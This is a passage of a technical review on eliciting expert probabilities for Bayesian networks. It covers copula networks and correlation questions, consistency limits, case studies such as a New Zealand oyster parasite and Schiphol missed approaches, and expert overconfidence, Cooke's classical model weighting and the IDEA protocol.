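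Hanea and colleagues proved that these inputs determine exactly one joint distribution, given the graph, continuous marginal distributions and a copula in which zero correlation means independence. The correlations on the arrows can take any values between −1 and 1 without contradicting each other.

The table compares how many answers the expert gives for a child whose parents are independent of each other. The expert either gives three quantiles for each variable in the copula network or fills in three-state tables.

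| Parents | Quantiles | Correlations | Total for copula network | Child's table | Parents' probabilities | Total for three-state tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 19 | 162 | 8 | 170 |
| 6 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 1,458 | 12 | 1,470 |

Published comparisons sometimes exaggerate how much this approach reduces the number of questions. Hanea and colleagues count 12,140 probabilities for the flight crew model, against eight marginal distributions and eight correlations. But this assumes ten states per variable, and nobody would ask an expert for that many probabilities. With two states per variable, the same graph needs only 22 free probabilities, fewer than the 24 quantiles and eight correlations of the continuous version, though it loses a great deal of detail. Shortcuts such as ranked nodes can also reduce the number of questions about as much as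 a copula does.

A copula network can also make direct use of records of single variables. Morales, Kurowicka and Roelen (2008), in *Eliciting conditional and unconditional rank correlations from conditional probabilities*, modelled missed approaches, in which a pilot abandons a landing and circles back to try again. They had data on all six causes in the model, from 172 flights for fuel weight to 27 million observations for visibility, and used these distributions as they were. In an earlier discrete version, the team had struggled to find probability tables that agreed with the records.

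The drawback is that someone also has to supply the child's marginal distribution, which a discrete network calculates from its tables. An adjuster without records has to think about all floods at once, including the many small ones that nobody reports.

### Three ways to ask about a correlation

The most direct way to elicit a rank correlation is to ask the expert for a number from −1 to 1. Analysts can also offer a scale of words, such as "weak" and "strong", and convert the answer to a number. Morales and colleagues regard the verbal scale as a starting point for discussion because the conversion is informal.

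Another way is to ask for a conditional exceedance probability: "Suppose the water was deeper than in half of all floods. What is the probability that damage was also above its median?" An answer of 0.5 means that learning the depth was above its median does not change the adjuster's probability that damage was too, and 1 means that damage is always above its median when depth is. With a normal copula, the answer P gives ρ = sin(π(P − ½)).

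Analysts can replace the median with another quantile, but the conversion then depends much more on the choice of copula. Some answers also become impossible. For example, three quarters of floods exceed the 25% quantile of depth, and three quarters exceed the 25% quantile of damage. At least half must therefore exceed both, so the answer cannot be lower than 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

To use this form, the expert has to know where the medians are. The wording can also be very awkward. Morales and colleagues questioned one expert, an airline pilot and researcher, who first estimated the number of missed approaches in 100,000 flights at Schiphol airport. They then asked him to imagine choosing the 50,000 flights with above-median distance to the aircraft in front, and to give the probability that these had more missed approaches than half his median estimate. He said 0.15, which gave a rank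 correlation of −0.88.

A more serious problem with the wording is that the answer depends partly on how sure the expert is that an effect exists, when the analyst wants to know how strong the effect is. Suppose an expert knows the total number exactly and is certain that greater distance lowers it by 1%. Ignoring chance fluctuations, the count for the chosen flights must then be below half the total. The expert should answer zero, which converts to a correlation of −1 even though the effect is small. Asking about individual cases avoids this problem.

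The concordance question compares two such cases: "Two flooded houses are chosen at random, and house A had deeper water than house B. What is the probability that A also had more damage?" If the answer is P, the correlations are

τ = 2P − 1, ρ = sin(πτ/2) and r = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

τ is Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation, which is the probability that the two houses are in the same order for depth and damage minus the probability that they are in opposite orders. The formula for τ holds for any continuous variables. The other two need the normal copula, under which the concordance question and the exceedance question about medians have the same answer.

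The last two columns below show the positions in the overall damage distribution that each answer implies for a flood at the 90% quantile of depth.

| Answer P | τ | ρ | r | Median damage | 90% range of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 5% to 95% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 65% | 12% to 98% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 82% | 40% to 98% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 89% | 76% to 96% |

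When the answer is near 0.5, changing it by five percentage points changes r by about 0.15. Experts who round to the nearest tenth can therefore create or remove a noticeable correlation. Showing the adjuster the implied damage at one or two depths would help catch such errors, because few people know what a correlation of 0.3 looks like.

Researchers disagree about which question is best to ask. Morales and colleagues recommend asking for exceedance probabilities. In the 2022 oyster study, Hanea and colleagues consider it best to ask for correlations directly. Ramousse and colleagues find concordance more intuitive for physical quantities but say it may be unsuitable for rare events.

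### Earlier answers limit later ones

Any combination of values for the correlations on the arrows is consistent, but most of these correlations are conditional, and conditional correlations are hard to judge. Analysts therefore often ask experts for ordinary correlations and calculate the conditional ones from them. However, the values given for some ordinary correlations limit the possible values of the others.

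Ramousse and colleagues give the example of three variables in which the first has a correlation of 0.5 with the second and 0.7 with the third. The correlation between the second and third must then be between

0.5 × 0.7 − √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.7²)) = −0.27

and, with a plus sign before the square root, 0.97. In terms of concordance, an expert who answers 67% and 75% to the first two questions has to answer between 41% and 92% to the next. These limits apply to ρ. If 0.5 and 0.7 are rank correlations, the limits are −0.22 and 0.96.

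The restriction is tighter for the house because the graph has no arrow between depth and warning time. If ρ is 0.71 for depth and damage, depth explains half of the variance in the damage scores (0.71² ≈ 0.5). Warning time can explain at most the other half, so its correlation with damage must be between −0.71 and 0.71. An adjuster who answered 75% to the question about depth therefore cannot consistently say that the house with the longer warning has more damage in fewer than 25% of pairs.

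If the adjuster says 40%, then ρ = −0.31 and the conditional correlation for the arrow is −0.31/√(1 − 0.5) = −0.44. At 2.1 metres, median damage is then about 90,000 euros with the warning at its 10% quantile and 46,000 euros with it at its 90% quantile.

The exceedance method adds one parent at a time. After giving 0.15 for flights with a large distance to the aircraft in front, the pilot considered flights that also had strong cross winds. Any answer up to 0.3 would have been consistent with his first, and he gave 0.18. Repeating 0.15 would have meant that cross wind made no difference once the distance was known. After each estimate, the analysts showed him the limits so that he could check his consistency. They report that this helped him understand dependence and accept the method.

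The questions become strange, however. In the last one, all six causes were above their medians, which happens on one flight in 64 if the causes are independent. The pilot changed his answer from 0.22 to 0.24, which gave a conditional correlation of 0.11 for fuel weight. A little rounding could have removed or reversed the effect.

Still, he finished in two and a half hours, after seven questions. With the intervals the team used for a discrete version, the table would have had over 1.2 million entries. In the finished network, the average number of missed approaches rose from 200 per 100,000 flights to 379 when the distance was 2 nautical miles and the cross wind 20 knots. Morales and colleagues did not compare this figure with actual flights under those conditions.

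*Matlatzinca* (Rongen and Morales-Nápoles, 2024) describes free software that does these calculations during an interview. The expert or analyst draws the graph and enters either kind of correlation for each arrow. The program shows the range of ordinary correlations still possible and updates it after every answer. It also draws curves that relate each correlation to exceedance probabilities. Seven experts used it to estimate extreme flows on the river Meuse. Version 1.0 cannot score experts or combine their answers.

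### An oyster parasite in New Zealand

Hanea and colleagues (2022) used a copula network to model *Bonamia ostreae*, a parasite that kills flat oysters and was first detected in New Zealand in 2015. Published research covered either this parasite in European oysters or a related parasite in the local oyster species, so the team relied heavily on experts. Twenty experts commented on the graph, and 18 of them then answered more than 100 questions using the IDEA procedure, with a two-day workshop between their first and second answers.

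Only six of the answers the model needed were correlations. Five described how the number of parasites in an infected oyster varies with the oyster's health, size and reproductive state, the water temperature and the parasites in the water. The sixth linked the number of parasites to the time until the oyster dies. Three more correlations came from data. The team kept the distance between oysters and the stress of handling out of the correlations by building a separate version of the model for each of four scenarios.

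The experts found it unintuitive to express the link between parasites in the water and the share of infected oysters as a correlation, so they asked for a different kind of question for that arrow. They gave distributions for the infected share at low, moderate and high parasite levels, and the analysts calculated a correlation from them. This was similar to filling in a table, which the method's designers had wanted to spare the experts.

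Experts gave a range and a best estimate for each correlation. The team took a simple average of the best estimates because its calibration questions, which test experts against known answers, did not cover correlations. The averaged correlations were mutually inconsistent, so the analysts replaced them with the nearest consistent set.

For example, suppose three variables have proposed correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0. This is impossible, because two variables that both follow a third so closely must also be correlated with each other. The nearest possible set, by squared differences, is 0.74, 0.74 and 0.11. Using this set makes the calculation work, but no expert stated those beliefs. The problem arises when analysts collect correlations separately, from different people or from a mixture of judgement and data. Averaging complete and consistent sets from each expert never causes it.

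Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that the final correlations do not match all the averages, and that mixing several methods may have introduced biases they cannot correct. The results were plausible. The average logarithm of the number of parasites released was 8.7 in an ordinary January and 10.3 in a hot January with many oysters recovering from breeding. The experts accepted the group's estimates, but there were no independent data to test them. The team presents the model as a proof of concept.

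### Air handling units in Dutch buildings

Ramousse and colleagues tried concordance questions on a network for air handling units, the machines that filter, heat and cool the air in large buildings. The network had eight variables and ten arrows, so each of the five experts answered ten questions. For one question, they compared two buildings and gave the probability that the one with the newer unit had fans in better condition.

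Three of the experts gave high correlations and had to revise their answers several times because the numbers were inconsistent. One of them understood the mathematics but felt that the limits prevented him from expressing his experience. Two experts found the questions vague. They did not see how they could infer much about a unit's fans from its age when they knew nothing else about the building.

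The researchers then combined the answers, giving more weight to experts who did well on questions about rainfall at three Dutch weather stations. They had no data on the condition of the units, so they tested the network on imaginary cases. Heating and cooling coils last about 20 to 25 years, but for a 40-year-old unit maintained every six months, the network gave a 26% probability that the coils were in the best of six conditions, and no chance that they were in either of the two conditions just above the worst. In another test of old units, changing the quality of design and construction from very poor to excellent raised the probability that the fans were in reasonable condition or better from 0% to 90%.

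Ramousse and colleagues therefore advise against using the model in practice, though they want researchers to explore concordance questions further. The study doesn't show whether the questions worked, because the failures may have had other causes. Four of the five experts said that the graph should include environmental conditions, because polluted air wears out filters quickly. The marginal distributions, which strongly affect the results, came from a simple procedure in which one expert gave answers and a second reviewed them.

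The researchers suggest holding other variables fixed in the question, which would answer the complaint about vagueness. For the house, the analyst would describe two homes with the same depth of water, say that A had the longer warning, and ask how likely A is to have less damage. The answer gives the conditional correlation directly, so earlier answers cannot restrict it. An adjuster who said 60% without this condition should now say 64%, because differences in depth no longer obscure the effect of the warning. The formulas for τ and ρ still apply if the copula is normal.

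### Relationships that rise and then fall

A rank correlation describes a relationship that mostly goes in one direction. If damage were high at both ends of a scale and low in the middle, r could be close to zero despite a strong link, and the normal copula would treat the variables as independent. The oyster parasite, for example, survives better at 15 °C than at 25 °C, but seems to die or stop multiplying close to freezing. Hanea and colleagues modelled its survival with a separate formula based on laboratory data.

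Rank correlations also handle thresholds poorly. Damage may jump when the water reaches the electrical sockets, but a rank correlation captures only that damage rises with depth. Even if the damage distribution has two peaks, the normal copula makes the probability that a house is near the high-damage peak rise smoothly as the water gets deeper.

### Extreme floods depend on the copula

Two copulas can both fit every answer the adjuster gave but give different probabilities of extreme damage at extreme depths. The Gumbel copula makes high values more likely to occur together than the normal copula does. With τ = 0.5 for both, they give the following probabilities that damage exceeds a given quantile of its distribution when depth exceeds the same quantile of its own.

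| Quantile | Normal copula | Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 99% | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 99.9% | 0.17 | 0.59 |

The exceedance question about medians cannot distinguish between the normal and Gumbel copulas. For the deepest 1% of floods, though, the Gumbel copula makes damage in the top 1% more than twice as likely as the normal copula does. *Probabilistic modelling of atmosphere-surface coupling with a copula Bayesian network* (2025) defines *upper tail dependence* as the limit of these probabilities as the quantile nears 100%. For the normal copula, this limit is zero unless the correlation is perfect, so an insurer who uses that copula in effect assumes that the very worst floods and losses rarely coincide.

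The analyst could ask about the tail separately: "Of the deepest tenth of floods, what share are also among the costliest tenth?" An answer near 47% would support the normal copula, and one near 62% would support the Gumbel. An adjuster probably could not tell the two percentages apart, since such floods are rare by definition.

*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) suggests matching the copula to what the analyst knows. Pairwise correlations may justify a normal copula, and knowledge about extremes may justify one with tail dependence, such as the Gumbel. An analyst with no defensible information about dependence can calculate the widest possible bounds, but these are often too wide to be useful. For example, if the adjuster has described depth and damage only separately, the probability that both are in their top tenth could be anything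 from 0 to 10%. The paper also says that the elicitation of dependence "remains underdeveloped" and calls for methods suited to experts who have never heard of copulas.

### One strength for every situation

The normal copula requires each conditional correlation to be constant. Hanea and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that two variables might move in the same direction when a third is low and in opposite directions when it is high. Their theory allows correlations to vary like this, but asking experts about them and calculating with them would be much harder.

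In the house example, a constant correlation means that changing the warning from its 90% to its 10% quantile multiplies median damage by 1.95 at every depth. That adds about 20,000 euros at 0.9 metres and 44,000 euros at 2.1 metres. The adjuster never said that warnings save more in deep water; this pattern follows from the lognormal shape of the damage distribution. It happens to agree with the adjuster's earlier answers. But an adjuster who thinks a warning is useless above 3 metres, because the water reaches the upper floor, cannot express this with a single correlation.

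### Correlations have no direction

The correlation between depth and damage is the same in both directions, and a network with the arrow reversed can give exactly the same joint distribution. Hanea notes in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Belief Nets versus Vines* that networks with different arrows can be wholly equivalent, and that we cannot infer the direction of influence from data on several variables, so the direction has to come from knowledge of the causes.

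In this method, experts also answer questions about learning a depth rather than setting it. Their answers therefore overstate how much a sluice gate could save by lowering the water if the graph omits the type of flood.

The marginal distributions can also mislead. Suppose a new drainage channel halves the depth of every flood. An analyst might enter the new depths and leave the other inputs alone, since the mathematics allows any combination. The predicted distribution of damage would not change, because it is itself an input. The analyst should first use the old inputs to calculate the distribution of damage at each depth, then keep those conditional distributions and apply the new depths. Median damage then falls from 30,000 to about 16,000 euros, provided that the graph omits no common cause of depth and damage.

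Despite these limits, some models built with this method have hundreds of variables, including the networks Hanea describes for the health effects of eating fish and for air transport safety. However, *Non-parametric Bayesian networks* (Hanea, Morales Napoles and Ababei, 2015) calls the use of continuous variables in Bayesian networks "an area fraught with difficulty".

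## Bias and overconfidence in experts' answers

Errors in experts' answers pass into the probability tables, fitted curves and copulas built from them. If the loss adjuster's 5% and 95% quantiles for damage at one depth are too close together, SHELF's extension method copies the narrow range to every other depth. Asking more experts removes some errors, because one person's high guess offsets another's low one, but it does little about errors that most people make in the same direction.

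### Ranges that are too narrow

In 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa reported on people who had given 25% and 75% quantiles for quantities they did not know. Half of the true values should have fallen between the two quantiles, but only a third did, according to a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025).

When people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the true value, the ranges typically contain it about half the time, as McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. If the errors are normally distributed, such ranges would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain 90% of true values. McKenzie and colleagues asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego about both the IT industry and the university. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident.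 The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, but the ranges were narrower.

The largest collection of professional studies, from Roger Cooke and colleagues, consists of experts' answers to calibration questions, for which the analyst knows or will soon know the truth. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, plotted where the true value fell in the expert's distribution for 6,761 such answers from 526 experts in 49 studies. Far too many true values lay at the very low and very high ends of the distributions.

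In a 2018 elicitation on ice sheets and sea level, twenty experts each answered 16 calibration questions. The detailed table of their answers shows that the true value fell inside the expert's 90% range in 173 of 320 cases and on its edge, to the table's three decimals, in another 19. The hit rate was therefore between 54% and 60%. One expert's ranges contained at least 14 of the 16 true values, and another's contained at most 4.

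*A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed about 5,000 ranges from the older part of Cooke's collection and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions. This variation makes it hard to correct the ranges afterwards by widening them all. Some analysts ask for less extreme quantiles instead. *Health Opportunity Costs* used 80% ranges because people are usually less overconfident about them.

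### Anchors and memorable cases

Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting it too little. In a 1974 article, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

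In an elicitation, the anchor is often the expert's own previous answer. An adjuster who starts from a best guess of 60,000 euros and moves too little in each direction will give too narrow a range. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* suggests that anchoring may explain part of the overconfidence that analysts often see. SHELF asks for the extremes first partly to guard against anchoring. Anchoring can also affect a series of questions about different water depths. If the adjuster has just said 40,000 euros for 1 metre, the answer for 2 metres may be too close to it, which would make the fitted effect of depth too small.

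People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1973 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman played recorded lists of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who judged whether their list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

A loss adjuster is likely to remember a house that collapsed better than the dozens that dried out. This would make heavy damage seem more common than it is, especially at water depths where the adjuster has seen few houses. The paper on environmental health recommends asking experts for written reasons, which can help the analyst notice when an answer rests on one dramatic case.

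### Conditional questions in the wrong direction

In 1982, the physician David Eddy described a problem he had given to doctors. A patient has a breast lump that her doctor thinks has a 1% chance of being cancer. An X-ray test detects 79% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of harmless lumps. The test is positive, so the probability of cancer is

0.01 × 0.79 / (0.01 × 0.79 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.08

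Eddy reported that about 95 out of 100 doctors estimated the probability of cancer given a positive test at around 75%. They had apparently confused it with the probability of a positive test given cancer.

A loss adjuster could make the same mistake. Suppose 200 of 1,000 flooded houses stood in deep water. Heavy damage occurred in 100 of those 200 houses and in 25 of the other 800. An adjuster who mostly handles large claims will know that 80% of heavily damaged houses (100 of 125) had been in deep water. The network uses the probability of heavy damage given deep water, which is only 50% (100 of 200). Giving counts of houses, as here, makes the two probabilities easier to tell apart. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* lists neglect of such background rates among the biases that a good elicitation should counter, and recommends training the experts.

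Experts who distinguish P(A|B) from P(B|A) may still overestimate one of them. In 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 165 people which was more probable: that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two are equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations, because P(A|B) = P(B|A) whenever P(A) = P(B). Only 75 people said they were equal, while 69 chose the first and 21 chose the second. People seem to find it easier to reason from a cause to its effect, and they mistake this ease for a stronger connection.

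An analyst building a causal model usually asks how likely an effect is given its cause, which may lead an adjuster to exaggerate how well water depth predicts flood damage. The analyst can check for this by asking a few questions in reverse. If deep water and heavy damage each occur in a fifth of floods, the adjuster should give the same probability for heavy damage given deep water as for deep water given heavy damage. If the two probabilities differ, the adjuster has made an error and still has to work out which answer is wrong.

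### Scoring experts with known answers

Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, measures each expert's calibration instead of assuming it. In *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, Cooke describes the calculation for experts who give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These quantiles divide the scale into four intervals with stated probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

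Suppose an adjuster answers ten calibration questions, such as the average repair bill in a particular town after a past flood. Two true values fall below the 5% quantile, three in each of the middle intervals and two above the 95% quantile. The observed shares are s = (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2). The analyst compares them with p using

I(s,p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

which is 0.311 here. If the adjuster's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N·I(s,p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, where N is the number of questions. In this case it is 20 × 0.311 = 6.2. The probability of a value at least this large is about 0.10, and this p-value is the adjuster's calibration score.

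The approximation is rough for so few questions, as Nane and Cooke acknowledge. The exact probability, calculated from every way ten true values can fall into the four intervals, is 0.06. The score also depends on the number of questions. The same shares over 20 questions would score 0.006, because chance is less likely to produce such a poor record over more questions.

The score depends on both the width and the location of the ranges. If all ten true values fell inside the adjuster's 90% ranges but nine of them were above the adjuster's medians, the score would be 0.024 because the ranges, though wide enough, would be too low.

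Most experts are poorly calibrated. Cooke reports that only 140 of 530 experts in studies since 2006 would pass a calibration test at the usual 5% level. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, recalculated the scores of 453 experts from 45 studies and found that 75% were below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the experts were perfectly calibrated.

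The same score works for conditional distributions if the calibration question fixes the values of the parent variables, as in a question about average damage in houses that had 1 metre of water and no warning. Rank correlations need a different score.

### From scores to weights

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use. The classical model therefore also scores informativeness, using the relative information formula to measure how concentrated an expert's distribution for each question is compared with a uniform distribution. To set the range of the uniform distribution, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains the true value and every expert's quantiles, and usually extends it by 10% at each end.

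Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 400,000 euros. An adjuster whose quantiles are 20,000, 60,000 and 150,000 euros has an informativeness of 0.86. If the quantiles are instead 40,000, 60,000 and 105,000 euros, the range between the outer two is half as wide and the informativeness rises to 1.44.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration times their average informativeness. In the table, three adjusters each answer ten questions, and each adjuster's ranges are half as wide as those of the adjuster in the row above.

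| Adjuster | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 80% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.44 | 16% |
| C | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.014 | 2.05 | 3% |

Calibration dominates because its scores vary much more, typically by a factor of 10,000 or more between the best and worst experts in a single study.

The model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.05, C would drop out. Cooke includes the cut-off so that, over many questions, experts get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. This requirement doesn't determine the cut-off's value, so the analyst tries different values and keeps the one that gives the pooled distribution the best score. Often only one or two experts are then left with any weight.

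Pooling here means taking a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Averaging their quantiles instead gives very different results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as the originals and which neither expert considers likely. Averaging the probabilities spreads the result from 0 to 11. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, quantile averages failed the 5% calibration test in 28 of 49 studies, while performance-weighted distributions failed it in 3.

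### Whether the weights improve predictions

Performance weights require calibration questions, which take time to find, so these weights are worth using only if they do better than equal weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes early comparisons for judging the pooled distributions by the classical model's own formula, calibration times informativeness, and for using the same questions that had determined the weights.

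To address the second criticism, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions, scored the pooled distributions on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten questions). Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and their combined score was typically about 1.6 times as high.

The advantage of performance weights came entirely from narrower distributions. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights (perfect calibration would give 0.5). The difference is hard to interpret because two or three questions are too few to test calibration well. An insurer who mainly fears underestimating large losses might still prefer equal weights.

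Judging results by the model's own formula remains a problem, but Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the medians were from the true values. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as combining their distributions with performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as combining them with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling whole distributions rather than medians. Performance weights added much less, even though they had been fitted to the same questions used to measure the errors.

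For one food safety question, experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. A few very high answers raised the average of 48 experts' medians to 533, but the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200.

Calleo tested the weights on new questions using a different measure, the error in the predicted quantiles. The eight experts were simulated, so the right answers and each expert's faults were known. Performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, which is the usual practice, the change ranged from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase. This suggests analysts should be wary of giving nearly all the weight to one or two experts.

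Critics also doubt that an expert's score reflects lasting skill rather than fatigue or a lucky set of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's experts, 1,000 times per study. If the differences between experts were only noise, real panels would look like shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, and chance would produce only two or three such studies. Shuffling lowers the average because it mixes a good expert's answers with everyone else's, so hardly anyone scores well. Cooke and colleagues estimate that noise could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

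Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found less variation between experts than between questions, and concluded that selecting experts with calibration questions would probably gain little. More recent data partly support this conclusion. In 10,189 answers from 40 panels, Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that the question explained 40% of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' distributions, and the expert only 8%. But the expert mattered more than the question in whether the truth fell inside the 90% range. Some questions surprise almost everyone, but experts also differ in how wide they make their ranges, which calibration questions can detect.

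Related questions can make the scores misleading. If all ten calibration questions concern repair bills in the same year, one unexpected jump in builders' prices could push every true value above the adjuster's median, and the score would count this as ten separate misses. In three studies that asked about the same kinds of quantity in several regions and periods, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Most of the overconfidence remains after correcting for this. If every study's questions were counted as half as many independent ones, 53% of the 453 experts would still score below 0.05.

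Calibration questions also have to test the knowledge that the model needs. In *Evidence-Based Expert Judgment in Flood Risk*, Rongen (2024) describes experts who estimated when individual dike sections along the Dutch Rhine would fail. Those with the best scores expressed uncertainty well but lacked the technical knowledge to give accurate probabilities for every way a dike can fail. When Rongen scaled their answers up to the whole river, the failure probabilities were not credible. The experts did better when asked directly for the river flow at which at least one dike would fail.

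### The IDEA procedure

The food security, honey bee and oyster modelling projects used IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts answer privately in two rounds. Between rounds, a facilitator shows the group everyone's first answers without names, and the experts compare their evidence and reasons and check that they all understood the question the same way. The analyst pools the second answers, usually with equal weights.

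For a continuous quantity, IDEA asks four questions in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the range you gave contains the true value?

The experts don't have to construct a 90% range, which people do badly. They choose a range that feels natural and then judge how good it is. Since each expert may state a different confidence, the analyst rescales all the ranges to a common level:

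lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × target / stated confidence

upper limit = best guess + (highest − best guess) × target / stated confidence

If the adjuster's best guess is 60 thousand euros, with 60% confidence in a range of 30 to 120 thousand, the distance from the best guess to each limit is multiplied by 90/60 = 1.5 to get a 90% range. The new limits are 60 − 30 × 1.5 = 15 thousand euros and 60 + 60 × 1.5 = 150 thousand euros.

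This rule is simple but has no strong justification. Under a bell curve, a 90% range is 1.95 times as wide as a 60% range, so a multiplier of 1.5 leaves the range too narrow. In other cases the lower limit can fall below zero, and the analyst has to cut it off. Rescaling also assumes that the stated confidence is accurate. If ranges that the adjuster calls 60% certain contain the truth only 40% of the time, the rescaled ranges will be too narrow as well.

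In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four questions in three studies. In these, 79 health specialists and ecologists predicted disease rates or populations of marine animals. After rescaling, their 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. In two of the studies, the four questions produced less overconfidence than asking directly for an 80% range, but the size of the benefit was very uncertain and the experts were still overconfident.

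The discussion seems to help too. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), 76 people in eight groups predicted 14 future measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. Their answers after the discussion were generally better than their first answers, and the pooled answers were almost always better than those of individuals. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without talking, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

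Pooling experts' ranges helps partly because it widens them when the experts disagree. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, reanalysed two earlier data sets and found that several simple ways of combining people's ranges reduced the usual overconfidence.

### Agreement or averaging

Experts using SHELF must agree on one distribution after their discussion, while those using IDEA can still disagree, and a formula combines their answers.

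The difference matters when experts hold separate views. Suppose one adjuster expects damage of 20,000 to 40,000 euros and another expects 80,000 to 100,000. An equal-weight pool has two peaks, with almost no probability between them. A SHELF group might discover that only the second adjuster was counting furniture, and then agree on a single narrow distribution for the building alone. IDEA's discussion could reveal the same misunderstanding. But if the experts disagree about how much damage floods cause, two peaks may fairly describe what they know, and a compromise at 60,000 euros would match neither expert's opinion.

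Agreement is also poor evidence of accuracy. In Cooke's 40 panels, experts who agreed more with their colleagues about which values to include in their ranges were better calibrated in well-calibrated panels but worse calibrated in poorly calibrated ones. These experts had not taken part in a SHELF discussion, which is meant to bring out reasons as well as reach agreement. But a confident or senior member can sway a group, and a final private answer gives the others a chance to keep their own view.

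*Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to New Zealand bays, found that talking in a group made experts less certain. This is probably an improvement, since the ranges experts give are usually too narrow.

SHELF lets a group use knowledge that a score cannot measure, such as the technical understanding that Rongen's best-scoring experts lacked. It also avoids the choice of weights, which *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* notes is itself uncertain. However, SHELF does not normally test experts on questions with known answers, so a group that is confidently wrong may never find out. Analysts can add calibration questions to SHELF or IDEA, and in IDEA they can use the scores as weights in the final step.

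## Testing and combining judgements about dependence

Cooke's classical model scores experts on one quantity at a time, so a good score does not show that they know how quantities move together. Suppose two loss adjusters give identical quantiles for water depth and damage in ten past floods, but one believes depth and damage are unrelated and the other believes they have a rank correlation of 0.9. Both get the same calibration score, because it depends only on how many true values fell in each interval. Yet copula networks built from each adjuster's judgements would predict very different damage at a depth of 2 metres.

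The two skills may also come from different experience. An adjuster learns what repairs cost one invoice at a time, but learning how depth and damage are correlated requires keeping both in mind while comparing many houses.

### Which questions get the most accurate answers

In 1997, Clemen and Reilly (1999) asked 58 business students about the monthly returns of three pairs of shares or share indices. For each pair, the students estimated the correlation directly and answered one question about concordance and one about conditional quantiles. An example of a conditional quantile question is "A man's height is at the 70% quantile for all men. At what quantile would you expect his weight to be?" An answer of 60% gives a rank correlation of (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.5) = 0.5.

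These are the results for the direct estimates.

| Pair | True correlation | Students' average estimate | Average error per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chrysler and a car industry index | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Chrysler and Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Over the three pairs, the average error was 0.24 for direct estimates, 0.25 for concordance and 0.24 for conditional quantiles. The students ranked the pairs correctly on average, but individual answers were poor. For Chrysler and the drug company Eli Lilly, a student who answered zero would have had about half the typical error. The students found direct estimates somewhat easier than the other questions, though they had all met correlations before.

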